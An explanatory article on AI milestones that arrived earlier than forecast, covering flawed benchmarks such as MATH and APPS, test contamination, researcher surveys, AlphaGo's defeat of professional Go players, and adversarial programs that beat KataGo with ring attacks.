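# AI milestones that surprised forecasters without an exploitable benchmark

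## The easy-benchmark explanation and what would test it

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when AI systems will reach a milestone, such as beating professional players at a board game or solving olympiad mathematics problems. Surveys of researchers, prediction platforms and private bets have produced many of these forecasts since the mid-2010s. Some milestones arrived years before their forecast dates, while others came on time or late. Arguments about the early ones are often about how people judged success. Developers usually score a system on a benchmark, which is a standard test. Many benchmarks are static test sets, which are fixed collections of questions with stored answers that developers use repeatedly. The easy-benchmark explanation is that forecasters went wrong because a system could pass such a test without having the ability people thought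 the test measured.

Much of the discussion concerns a test called MATH. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the test, which contains 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, sorted by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. A computer compares the model's final answer with the stored one. The best model tested in the paper scored 6.9%. In August 2021, forecasters commissioned by the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, one of the dataset's makers, predicted a score of 52% by June 2025. Less than a year later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) presented Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on technical text. In a forum post titled *Minerva*, Wu (2022), one of the model's makers, put its score at 51% and pointed out that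 forecasters had expected that result in 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, called progress "much faster than predicted".

Earlier in 2022, Matthew Barnett had offered to bet money against rapid AI progress, with a score above 90% on MATH among the milestones. After Minerva, he put his chance of winning by 2026 at about 50%. He also downloaded the problems and read them, which he had not done before betting. Until then he had relied on the dataset authors' description and on examples that other people had picked out. A large part of the dataset was plug-and-chug exercises, where the solver puts numbers into a known formula, and some problems were simple enough for the calculation engine Wolfram Alpha to solve. He concluded that "the MATH dataset turned out to be surprisingly easy", and that language models had not turned out to be surprisingly good at mathematics.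 His median date for artificial general intelligence moved forward by only a few years.

### Five routes to a misleading score

An exploitable benchmark is a test on which a high score can come from leaked answers, shortcuts, weak grading or a large share of simple questions. Barnett's main complaint about MATH was that many of its problems are simple, which is hard to reconcile with the dataset paper. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that most of the problems go beyond a straightforward application of school mathematics, while Barnett estimated in a 2023 retrospective that about 80% of them do not. The human results suggest something in between. Six university students each spent an hour working on 20 problems by hand. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) got 18, losing points only to arithmetic slips. A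 test on which a student who dislikes mathematics scores 40% must contain many routine problems, though 20 problems are too few to say how many. If Barnett's 80% is right, a model could reach Minerva's score without solving any of the hard problems, but it would have to solve half of them to reach 90%.

The starting score of 6.9% also misled people because it came from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further on problems of this kind). Barnett thought that nobody had fine-tuned anything larger, in which case a higher score from a bigger model should have surprised no one. He was slightly wrong, because the team had also fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 with roughly nine times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it scored only 5.6%. But GPT-2 had first trained on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises, and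 OpenAI's interface did not allow the same for GPT-3, so the comparison hid much of what a larger model might have gained. The team also had the models give answers directly, without writing out their steps. Writing out the steps first lowered GPT-2's accuracy to 5.3%, but it helped Minerva.

A commenter who expected to win the bet argued that this point counted against Barnett. If models that existed at the time of the bet could already have earned a good part of the later score, then observers had underrated those models and should move their forecasts earlier. Barnett answered that he would not learn much from seeing a model do simple exercises if he already thought it could. Both replies are reasonable, but they concern different errors. Barnett's is about the simplicity of the test, while the commenter's is about the low starting score, which partly reflects how little anyone had tried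 to raise it. A low starting score gives no reason to think that the later, higher score overstates what the model can do.

Programming benchmarks can count wrong programs as correct. APPS is a static set of programming problems that accepts a program if it produces the right output on a stored list of test cases. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, randomly chose 50 APPS problems that a small version of their model had "solved" and read one accepted program for each. They found that 60% of these programs passed every stored test case but would have failed on other inputs, and another 10% were correct but too slow. On the team's own dataset, the share of wrong programs fell from 62% to 4% after they generated many more test cases and removed problems with too few tests. The model had 10,000 tries at each APPS problem, which gave wrong programs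 many chances to pass, so a system with one try would probably benefit less from the flaw. When the team tested AlphaCode on ten recent contests from Codeforces, it finished near the middle of the field, and the flaw did not affect that result because the competition site runs its own full set of hidden tests.

Barnett's bet also included a score above 80% on APPS as a milestone, and he later admitted that he had missed the problem. Li and colleagues showed how weak grading could produce an early pass, but they did not document one, because earlier systems had solved only about 1% to 5% of the tasks on such datasets.

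Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is hard to measure because outsiders seldom see that data. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) looked for it indirectly by comparing each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an invitational exam for strong American high-school students. One year's exam may be harder than the next, so the comparison used human entrants' results as a baseline. A model that matches a given human percentile in 2025 should match roughly the same percentile in 2024. Many models did better than that on the 2024 exam, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B did so by about 40. The gap was much smaller on the HMMT, a less prominent contest, as one would expect if fewer copies of its problems were in the training data.

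Ten or twenty points can bring a milestone forward when scores are rising fast, but they cannot account for most of the ability. On the four final-answer contests of 2025 in the same study, GPT-5 averaged 91%, and on the AIME and HMMT it scored higher than the top 1% of human entrants. That average may still be somewhat inflated, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after all four contests. Balunovic and colleagues also found that 8 of the 30 AIME problems for 2025, mostly the easier ones, had been online in a similar form beforehand.

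A benchmark that looks hard overall can also contain easier problems. FrontierMath consists of original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (Matolcsi, 2025) recounts a conversation in which Elliot Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, expected OpenAI's o3 to win an easy gold medal at the IMO after OpenAI announced that it had solved 25% of the problems. A smaller model, o3-mini, later scored 32% by OpenAI's count, but Matolcsi, a former IMO silver medallist, knew of no recent IMO problem that it could solve. It also repeatedly failed a problem from a Hungarian school competition that four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader had solved.

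FrontierMath accepts only answers that a computer can check, such as a whole number. As a problem-setter, Matolcsi had found it surprisingly hard to write creative problems with answers of that kind, so he suspected that some of the problems had turned out "unexpectedly idea-less and simple" for the model. o3-mini did nearly as well on the hardest of the three tiers, at 28%, as on the whole set, which fits his suspicion.

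There are reasons to discount this somewhat. Glazer replied that OpenAI had given the model far more reasoning time than the public version gets, and Epoch AI's own run of o3-mini reached only 11%. Part of the puzzle therefore came from comparing two differently equipped models. Later results also weaken the explanation. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a system of AI agents solved 23 of 48 problems in Tier 4, an additional and harder set. Epoch AI had thought some of these problems might remain unsolved for decades. Its staff entered the problems themselves, and the developers never saw them. A few problems that were easier than intended can more easily explain a score of a third on a mixed test than nearly half on its hardest part. Some of the test's defects also probably lowered the models' scores. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, and a model that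 solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong.

### When the task itself was easier than people thought

A person who says that a milestone "was easy" may instead be offering the easier-task explanation, which is that the ability was real but needed less general intelligence, or less new science, than people had assumed.

In his 2023 retrospective, Barnett did not separate flawed tests from overestimated difficulty. He faulted the tests themselves for MATH and APPS. For another milestone in the bet, a gold medal at the IMO, he wrote that the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a former contestant, may have exaggerated how hard gold is to win. That explanation doesn't involve leaked answers or careless grading. A system that wins gold under contest conditions can solve olympiad problems, so any mistake was in people's ideas about what that requires.

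A new test of the same ability can distinguish the two claims fairly well. If a system passed because of a flaw in the original test, its score should fall on a better one. Many models' scores did fall between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even after adjusting for difficulty. If the task was merely easier than people had thought, the score should hold up, but the system should lack other abilities that people expected to come with it.

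Some cases stay ambiguous. Matolcsi's point that final-answer problems and proofs call for different skills could be a criticism of FrontierMath as a measure of mathematics, or an observation that finding final answers is a real but limited skill. Which reading applies depends on how the forecast was worded. Reading the test would have helped someone who predicted a date for 90% on MATH, because that forecast was about a test. If the forecast was instead about an ability, such as when AI would match the best human entrants in a contest, inspecting a dataset would not have shown that the date was wrong.

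### What other ways of judging rule out

Four ways of judging an AI system don't use a static test set, though none of them closes all five routes. In adversarial play, the system faces opponents who are trying to beat it. In blind assessment, judges compare predictions with results that the predictors did not know when they submitted. Fresh problems are written for one occasion and kept private until the system attempts them. Open problems are questions that nobody had the answer to when the system attempted them.

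| Route to a misleading score | Adversarial play | Blind assessment | Fresh problems | Open problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple content | Closed if the opponents are strong | Partly open: some targets may be easy | Open: new problems can be routine | Partly open: experts may never have tried the problem |
| Low starting score from a weak model | Open: earlier programs may have been poor | Closed only where strong teams compete in every round | Open | Open: a first serious attempt has no baseline |
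| Weak grading | Closed: the rules decide who won | Closed if the measured result is accurate | Closed for answers with a reliable key; open where markers are lenient with proofs | Closed where experts or a proof checker go through every step |
| Contamination | Closed for the game as a whole, though a system may memorise openings | Closed | Mostly closed: similar problems may be online | Mostly closed: a forgotten paper may hold the answer |
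| Unexpectedly simple items in a hard test | Mostly closed: opponents look for weak points | Open if one average covers easy and hard targets | Open | Open if a long list includes neglected problems |

A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. It removes doubt about whether the proof is correct, but it doesn't show whether the theorem was hard to prove.

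Using new problems does the least to guard against easy ones. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* makes this point about the 2025 olympiad. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof system had solved four of six problems, including one rated hard. In 2025, newer language models solved five of six, but all five were significantly easier than the hardest problem AlphaProof had solved, and the sixth was significantly harder. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, but the contest didn't show whether they could solve a problem as hard as AlphaProof's hardest.

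Of the five routes, the low starting score is the hardest to eliminate by changing the format. When few people have worked on a problem with current methods, past results will look discouraging in any format, and a forecaster who extrapolates from them will predict the milestone too late. The formats on the right of the table therefore test the other four routes well but this one poorly.

### What the explanation predicts

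If the easy-benchmark explanation were complete, forecast misses would cluster on static test sets and be rare elsewhere. A forecast miss is an outcome to which a recorded forecast gave low probability, or one that came far from the forecast's median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Both early and late arrivals count as misses, because a group that is bad at predicting dates will err in both directions, and the quality of a test isn't needed to explain a few early arrivals among that group's forecasts.

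Three complications limit what the comparison can show. First, people remember surprises, so a list of famous ones is weak evidence unless it also includes the forecasts that turned out right. Second, a forecast that an event will happen in 2050 can already be proved too late, if the event has happened, but it can't yet be proved too early. Long-range forecasts therefore show an excess of early arrivals for now, whatever the format of the milestone. Third, a negative result would not refute Barnett's reading of MATH, because the easy-benchmark explanation could be right about that test and still fail to account for milestones that had no such test.

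Only forecasts recorded before the event can serve as evidence here. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer, and Open Philanthropy (2023) could compare each answer with the probability displayed when the question closed. Remarks made after the event are much weaker evidence. Barnett wrote in 2023 that anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have seen how poor his predictions were, but he also noted that few people had taken the other side when he offered the bet.

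Conditional statements are also hard to assess. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40% on MATH if accuracy kept rising with size as it had in their runs, and they said that real progress would need new algorithms. Readers took this as a sign that the test would last. But the calculation gave no date, and Minerva's developers changed the training text and the way of answering as well as the model's size. People can disagree about whether those changes count as the new algorithms the paper called for.

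### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of recorded forecasts by researchers comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the future of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the next two.

| Survey | Whom the organisers contacted | Replies | Response rate | Dates |
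|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 3 May to 28 June |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences (NIPS now under the name NeurIPS) | 738 | 17% | 12 June to 3 August |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues, including those two | 2,778 | 15% | 5 to 24 October |

Each survey included broad questions, such as when machines will outperform people at every task, and questions about specific tasks, with 32 tasks in 2016 and 39 in 2023. To keep the survey short, the organisers showed each person only four tasks, chosen at random. This left some tasks with as few as 24 answers in 2016, though each had around 250 in 2023.

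A task counts as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A laboratory that does the task proves it feasible, perhaps some months after it became so. If no laboratory does it, a forecast that it would be feasible may still have been right, because perhaps nobody cared to try.

Respondents answered in one of two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, they gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years form, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The forms are logically equivalent, but the fixed-years form produced later dates in all three surveys. In 2023 it doubled the time to a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task, from 17 years to 34. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged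 the curves across both forms, so the headline year for a task can differ from the plain median of the answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists those medians separately for each form.

Response rates were low, so people with strong views may have replied more often. For the first survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. A larger doubt is that the respondents know AI research but have no special training in forecasting. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues themselves take the gap between the two forms as a sign that the answers are not an accurate guide. The later surveys also kept every task from 2016, including any that a laboratory might already have achieved, so respondents could still give a future date for a completed task.

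The lists are well suited to examining the easy-benchmark explanation because none of the 32 tasks from 2016 requires a score on a static test set. The tasks include winning the World Series of Poker, beating the best StarCraft II players, folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant, and proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals.

### Measuring a miss

One item from 2016 shows how the measures work. It asks when AI will perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. In the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer for a 50% chance was 35 years, or 2051. In the fixed-years form, the median answers were 5% within ten years, 20% within twenty and 50% within fifty, which puts the date for a 50% chance at 2066. Suppose, for illustration, that a system had met the standard in 2025.

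The error in the median date would be 26 years by one form and 41 by the other. The forecast probability of feasibility by 2026 would be 5%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a higher score is worse. Here it would be (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90. Had the event not happened by 2026, it would have been (0.05 − 0)², or 0.0025. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

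A single bad score proves little, since one in twenty events forecast at 5% should happen. An average over many questions is better evidence. If exactly one in twenty of the events a forecaster puts at 5% happens, the average Brier score on them is 0.0475. A much higher average means that such events happen more often than forecast.

For a quantity such as a test score, forecasters can instead assign probabilities to a range of outcomes, and the natural measure is where in that range the result fell. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the best MATH score of June 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast he had made in July 2022, just after Minerva, which means he had expected slightly more progress than there was.

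The size of a date error depends heavily on how far ahead people were looking. The commissioned forecasts for MATH were off by about three years and the forecast in the hypothetical Putnam example by 26, but in both cases the event took about a quarter of the time allowed. In August 2021, forecasters allowed nearly four years for the MATH result, which took less than one. The Putnam system would have taken nine years instead of the expected 35.

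## Computer Go: predictions and matches against professionals

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Many people said this happened about ten years earlier than expected. The rules of the game determined the winner, so if AlphaGo really was early, a flawed test set cannot be the reason.

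### Why Go was hard for computers

A game program can look ahead by building a tree of moves and replies. If players have *b* choices per turn and a game lasts *d* turns, there are about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> possible games. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) gives 35<sup>80</sup> (roughly 10<sup>123</sup>) for chess and 250<sup>150</sup> (roughly 10<sup>360</sup>) for Go. No computer can search either tree to the end, so chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and score the positions they reach.

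Scoring a position is fairly easy in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, added up the values of the pieces and points for features that grandmasters had helped choose. In Go, a stone is worth something only if the opponent cannot capture it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, estimated that a program might have to search between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions to tell whether one group of stones would survive. A typical game can have more than ten such groups on the board at once, and what happens to one can affect whether its neighbours survive.

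Strong Go players would say that one side had "better shape" but could not explain or quantify this for programmers, David Levy wrote in the Huffington Post's *The Games Computers Play*. Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, had worked on game-playing programs for decades.

In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom got around the scoring problem by using Monte Carlo tree search in his program Crazy Stone. To judge a move, the program played many partly random games from that point to the end and counted the wins, spending more of its remaining time on the moves that had done best so far. Such a program needs very little knowledge of Go. Fuego, which its developers describe in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, was given only the basic rules. Programs like these began to beat professionals, but according to CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, only on a small 9-by-9 board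 or with a handicap, meaning that the program started with several extra stones on the board.

### What people predicted

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, made the longest forecast. In 1997 he told a New York Times reporter, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," and added that it might take even longer.

Ten years after Hut, Hsu wrote that a world-champion-level Go machine could be built within a decade, using the same brute-force search as Deep Blue. He knew that such forecasts had failed before. In 1957 Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Hsu supported his date with a calculation. A standard shortcut in chess programs reduces the effective number of choices per turn to about its square root, and a newer one seemed to reduce it to about its fourth root. The square root of 38, a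 typical number of choices in chess, is about 6. The fourth root of 200, his figure for Go, is just under 4, so a Go program with the newer shortcut would search a tree that grew no faster than Deep Blue's. To score the positions, he relied on faster hardware and on reusing the results of earlier local searches. He expected that a machine could soon examine more than 100 trillion positions per second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

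AlphaGo arrived within the ten years Hsu had predicted, but his reasoning about how it would happen was mostly wrong. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which Hsu had thought would play no significant part in beating the best players, and it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue.

Coulom's own forecast is the most quoted. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. The journalist Alan Levinovitz, whose article appeared in Wired that May, asked Coulom when a machine would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought even ten years might be too optimistic.

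Levy expected a Go program to reach world-champion level in "2035 or thereabouts". He reasoned that programmers could not make rapid progress if experts could not put their knowledge into words. His record in chess was good. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and won. He later predicted that a program would first defeat a reigning world champion in 1997. He published this account of his Go forecast in February 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten one professional, so readers have only his word that he had been giving the date for years, though he is unlikely to have invented a forecast that made him look bad.

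Other reports of what people had expected are vaguer. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association, recalled a feeling that professional level was "another 10 years or so" away. Youkyung Lee (2016) wrote in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* that the Go community had expected to wait a few generations. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote that experts, whom they did not name, had predicted at least another ten years. All three accounts date from after the first match, and their estimates differ by decades.

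### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains that every game in which both players can see the whole position has an optimal value function. This function gives the result from each position if both sides play perfectly. Nobody can calculate it for Go, so AlphaGo used one neural network to approximate it and another to choose which moves to consider.

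The policy network assigns a probability to each possible next move. DeepMind first trained it to imitate human experts, using 30 million moves from games between them. After four weeks of training on 50 graphics processors, it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%.

DeepMind wanted the program to beat experts, so it next trained the policy network through self-play. Versions of the network played each other, and after each game the training procedure made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved network won 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people. Without any lookahead, it could already beat leading Go programs that built enormous search trees.

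The value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. Training on data from 30 million self-play games reduced the difference between its estimates and the actual results. The network served the same purpose as counting pieces in chess, but nobody had to define good shape for it.

In a match, AlphaGo used both networks inside a Monte Carlo tree search. It simulated many continuations from the current position, using the policy network to select plausible moves and the value network to evaluate the positions they led to. It ran more simulations of moves that kept leading to good positions, then played the move that had done best. The policy network reduced the number of moves to consider at each turn, and the value network reduced the number of turns the program had to look ahead. For example, if a player had 250 legal moves at every turn and the network picked 5 of them,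 looking four turns ahead would involve 625 sequences instead of nearly four billion.

### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against other programs. Running on a single machine, it won 499 of 500 games, and it still won most games when it gave its opponents four free moves at the start. From 5 to 9 October 2015, it played the professional Fan Hui behind closed doors in London and won 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap.

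Fan had been European champion three times, but the strongest players were elsewhere. He was a 2-dan professional on a scale that goes up to 9, and CNRS News put him between 600th and 700th in the world. In January 2016, DeepMind announced the result and a match against Lee Sedol, who was 9 dan. Opinion was divided on who would win. Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had written the champion draughts program Chinook, said he would bet on the human, although he thought AlphaGo might be strong enough within a year or two. He noted that Deep Blue had started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 and had needed eight more years to beat Kasparov. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50% chance. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Conn that he could not confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer.

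Outsiders were judging AlphaGo by an old version. Lee Sedol based his forecast on the October games, in which he thought the program was slightly weaker than he was. DeepMind's engineers agreed that the October version would have lost to him, but said the current one was much stronger. CNRS News noted that only the engineers could test this, and thought their optimism might prove justified.

The match ran from 9 to 15 March in Seoul, and AlphaGo won 4–1, according to a University of Alberta timeline. Lee Sedol had predicted that he would win by that score. In May 2017 a later version also beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

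Leaked answers cannot explain these wins, because a game of Go soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol defied centuries of conventional wisdom and led people who play and study the game to explore new strategies.

### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

Soon after Fan Hui's defeat, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage questioned whether the result had come early. He knew of no rigorous survey of experts on when computers would master Go, and he thought the claim that it had happened a decade early rested on a few selected remarks, such as Coulom's. He and others had said on Twitter, well before the news, that Coulom was too pessimistic. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in four years. In 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group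 had essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage it would take five years at most. Game-AI experts at a gathering around that time also agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

Brundage was right that there was no proper poll. The AI Impacts surveys of researchers began in May 2016, seven weeks after the Seoul match. The closest equivalent was a show of hands in June 2012 at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary, attended by many winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The moderator counted down from 90 years in steps of ten. A fair number chose ten years, but only one person said less than ten. Some of those who chose ten years may have taken it to mean "within ten years". The programmer Ken Thompson had just told the audience how over-optimistic people had once been about computer chess, which probably led people to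 give longer estimates.

Brundage's own examples are selective too. Yamashita made his forecast in advance, but Bowling's became public only after AlphaGo had won. Calculating the trend is a better check. Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, and a common rule of thumb was that programs gained about one stone a year. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts one amateur grade as one stone, a 9-dan professional as 9 dan on the amateur scale, and a handicap of *n* stones as *n* − ½ grades. A program that beats a 9-dan professional with four extra stones therefore plays at about 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 dan. The table applies this conversion to four results, counting each professional as 9 dan.

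| Result | Estimated strength | Stones short of 9 dan | Date of catching up at one stone a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012: the program Zen beats a top professional with four stones | 5.5 dan | 3.5 | September 2015 |
| June 2012: Zen is rated 5 dan on the online server KGS | 5 dan | 4 | June 2016 |
| March 2013: Crazy Stone beats Yoshio Ishida with four stones | 5.5 dan | 3.5 | September 2016 |
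| March 2014: Crazy Stone beats Norimoto Yoda with four stones | 5.5 dan | 3.5 | September 2017 |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, six months after the earliest of these dates and before the other three. The estimates are rough because one game is weak evidence of a program's strength, rating systems differ, and an error of one or two stones moves the date by one or two years. The rule of thumb may also overstate the pace of progress. At the end of 1997, the leading program Handtalk played at about 6 kyu, ten grades below Zen's rating of June 2012. Extrapolating from Zen's rating at that pace, about 0.7 stones a year, gives a date of spring 2018.

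Even the slower rate gives a much earlier date than the experts predicted. For programs to take ten years to gain 3.5 stones, as Coulom suggested, they would have had to improve at about half their average speed since 1997. Levy's date implies about a quarter of that average.

The experts had a reason to expect a slowdown. Between 2000 and 2006, programs gained little from faster processors, and progress resumed only with Monte Carlo tree search. The table suggests another stall, since programs needed four stones in both 2012 and 2014. *Learning to Play* (2026) likewise describes programs before AlphaGo as stuck around strong amateur level for years. Levinovitz wondered whether they had reached a barrier between amateurs and professionals that only another breakthrough would remove. Deep neural networks soon provided one. According to computer-go.info, programmers began to consider them for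 Go late in 2014, a few months after Coulom's interview.

AlphaGo therefore arrived about when the 2012 trend predicted, but it was well ahead of other programs of its time. It could give them four free moves and still win, which by the same conversion put it at least 3.5 stones, or three and a half years of normal progress, ahead of them. Brundage accepted that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of reported performance, but argued that forecasters should have expected a jump once a large company put new effort, data and hardware into a problem that small teams had worked on. As with MATH, the starting score was low, in this case because programs written by one or two people had set the record.

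Coulom's forecast was still wrong, because a win without a handicap took about a year and a half rather than ten years. Levy's was off by 19 years. Hut and Levy had both reasoned from how hard the game seemed. Yamashita and Hsu had extended measured trends in playing strength or computing power, and their forecasts either came within about a year of the outcome or allowed for it. This is only weak evidence that extending trends works better, because there were so few forecasters.

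### Weak programs that beat KataGo

Lee Sedol tried to beat AlphaGo by playing good Go. An opponent who can study a program for months may find a different way to win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to find one for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Like AlphaGo, KataGo combines a policy network, a value network and tree search, but it learns from self-play without first imitating people.

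The team trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. While searching, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The team started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

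The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This was close to a loophole in the scoring. When the team barred KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The team then trained another adversary against the corrected program. This one exploited a weakness in KataGo's play by leading it to form a large ring of connected stones, then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than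 the best human players at that setting. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, learned it from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones. Other players used ring attacks against several other leading programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

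KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. Soon the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's type of network had caused the weakness.

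| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, version of December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones and cannot legally recapture | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, version of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
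| The same program | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same program | Ring, by that same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. After nine rounds the program rarely lost to attacks it had practised against, and the separately trained adversary almost never won when the program searched more. But new attacks kept working, and they usually took much less compute to train than the defended programs. Most were variations on the ring that a human player could handle as easily as the original. The vision transformer result suggests that the weakness doesn't come from one type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn about positions that neither side would create.

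AlphaGo may well have had a similar weakness in 2016, but these experiments cannot show that it did. They tested attacks on KataGo and similar programs, whereas AlphaGo was first trained on human games. The adversaries could also play any number of games against an unchanging copy, while Lee Sedol had five games against a program that had improved since its last public results. David Silver of DeepMind had worried before the match that people have "a lot of tricks up their sleeve", and if Lee Sedol had known of a trick like the ring, he might have won.

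The 2016 milestone is still valid, because Coulom and Levy were predicting when a program would beat professionals at Go, and AlphaGo did. An adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs does not show that KataGo is weak against good play, since a player can beat one opponent and still lose to someone that opponent always beats.

The ring attacks are evidence that a program can beat the best humans without a human understanding of Go, contrary to what some people might conclude from the match. In 1997 the Go programmer David Fotland said that a program would have to "play smart like a person". KataGo plays far better than any person but still misjudges a shape that amateurs quickly learn to recognise. This weakness fits the easier-task explanation, as does Coulom's remark in 2014 that the challenge of Go had nothing to do with making a human intelligence.

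The attacks also show a limit of judging programs by their games against strong opponents. Such opponents look for weak points mostly by playing well, and good play seldom leads to these rings. Professionals and amateurs had trained with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their adversary found it.

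## Poker, StarCraft and other competitive games

In Go, both players see the whole board and take turns. Other competitive games add hidden cards (poker), continuous action (the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2) or private negotiation (the board game Diplomacy). Between 2017 and 2022, AI systems beat strong human players at all of these. The contests had no answer key that could leak, but a program can still have an unfair advantage, such as faster reactions than any person.

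### Libratus and the betting odds

In no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player gets two private cards, shares up to five face-up cards with the others, and can bet as much as they have. Researchers used the two-player version, called heads-up, as their main test of play with hidden information.

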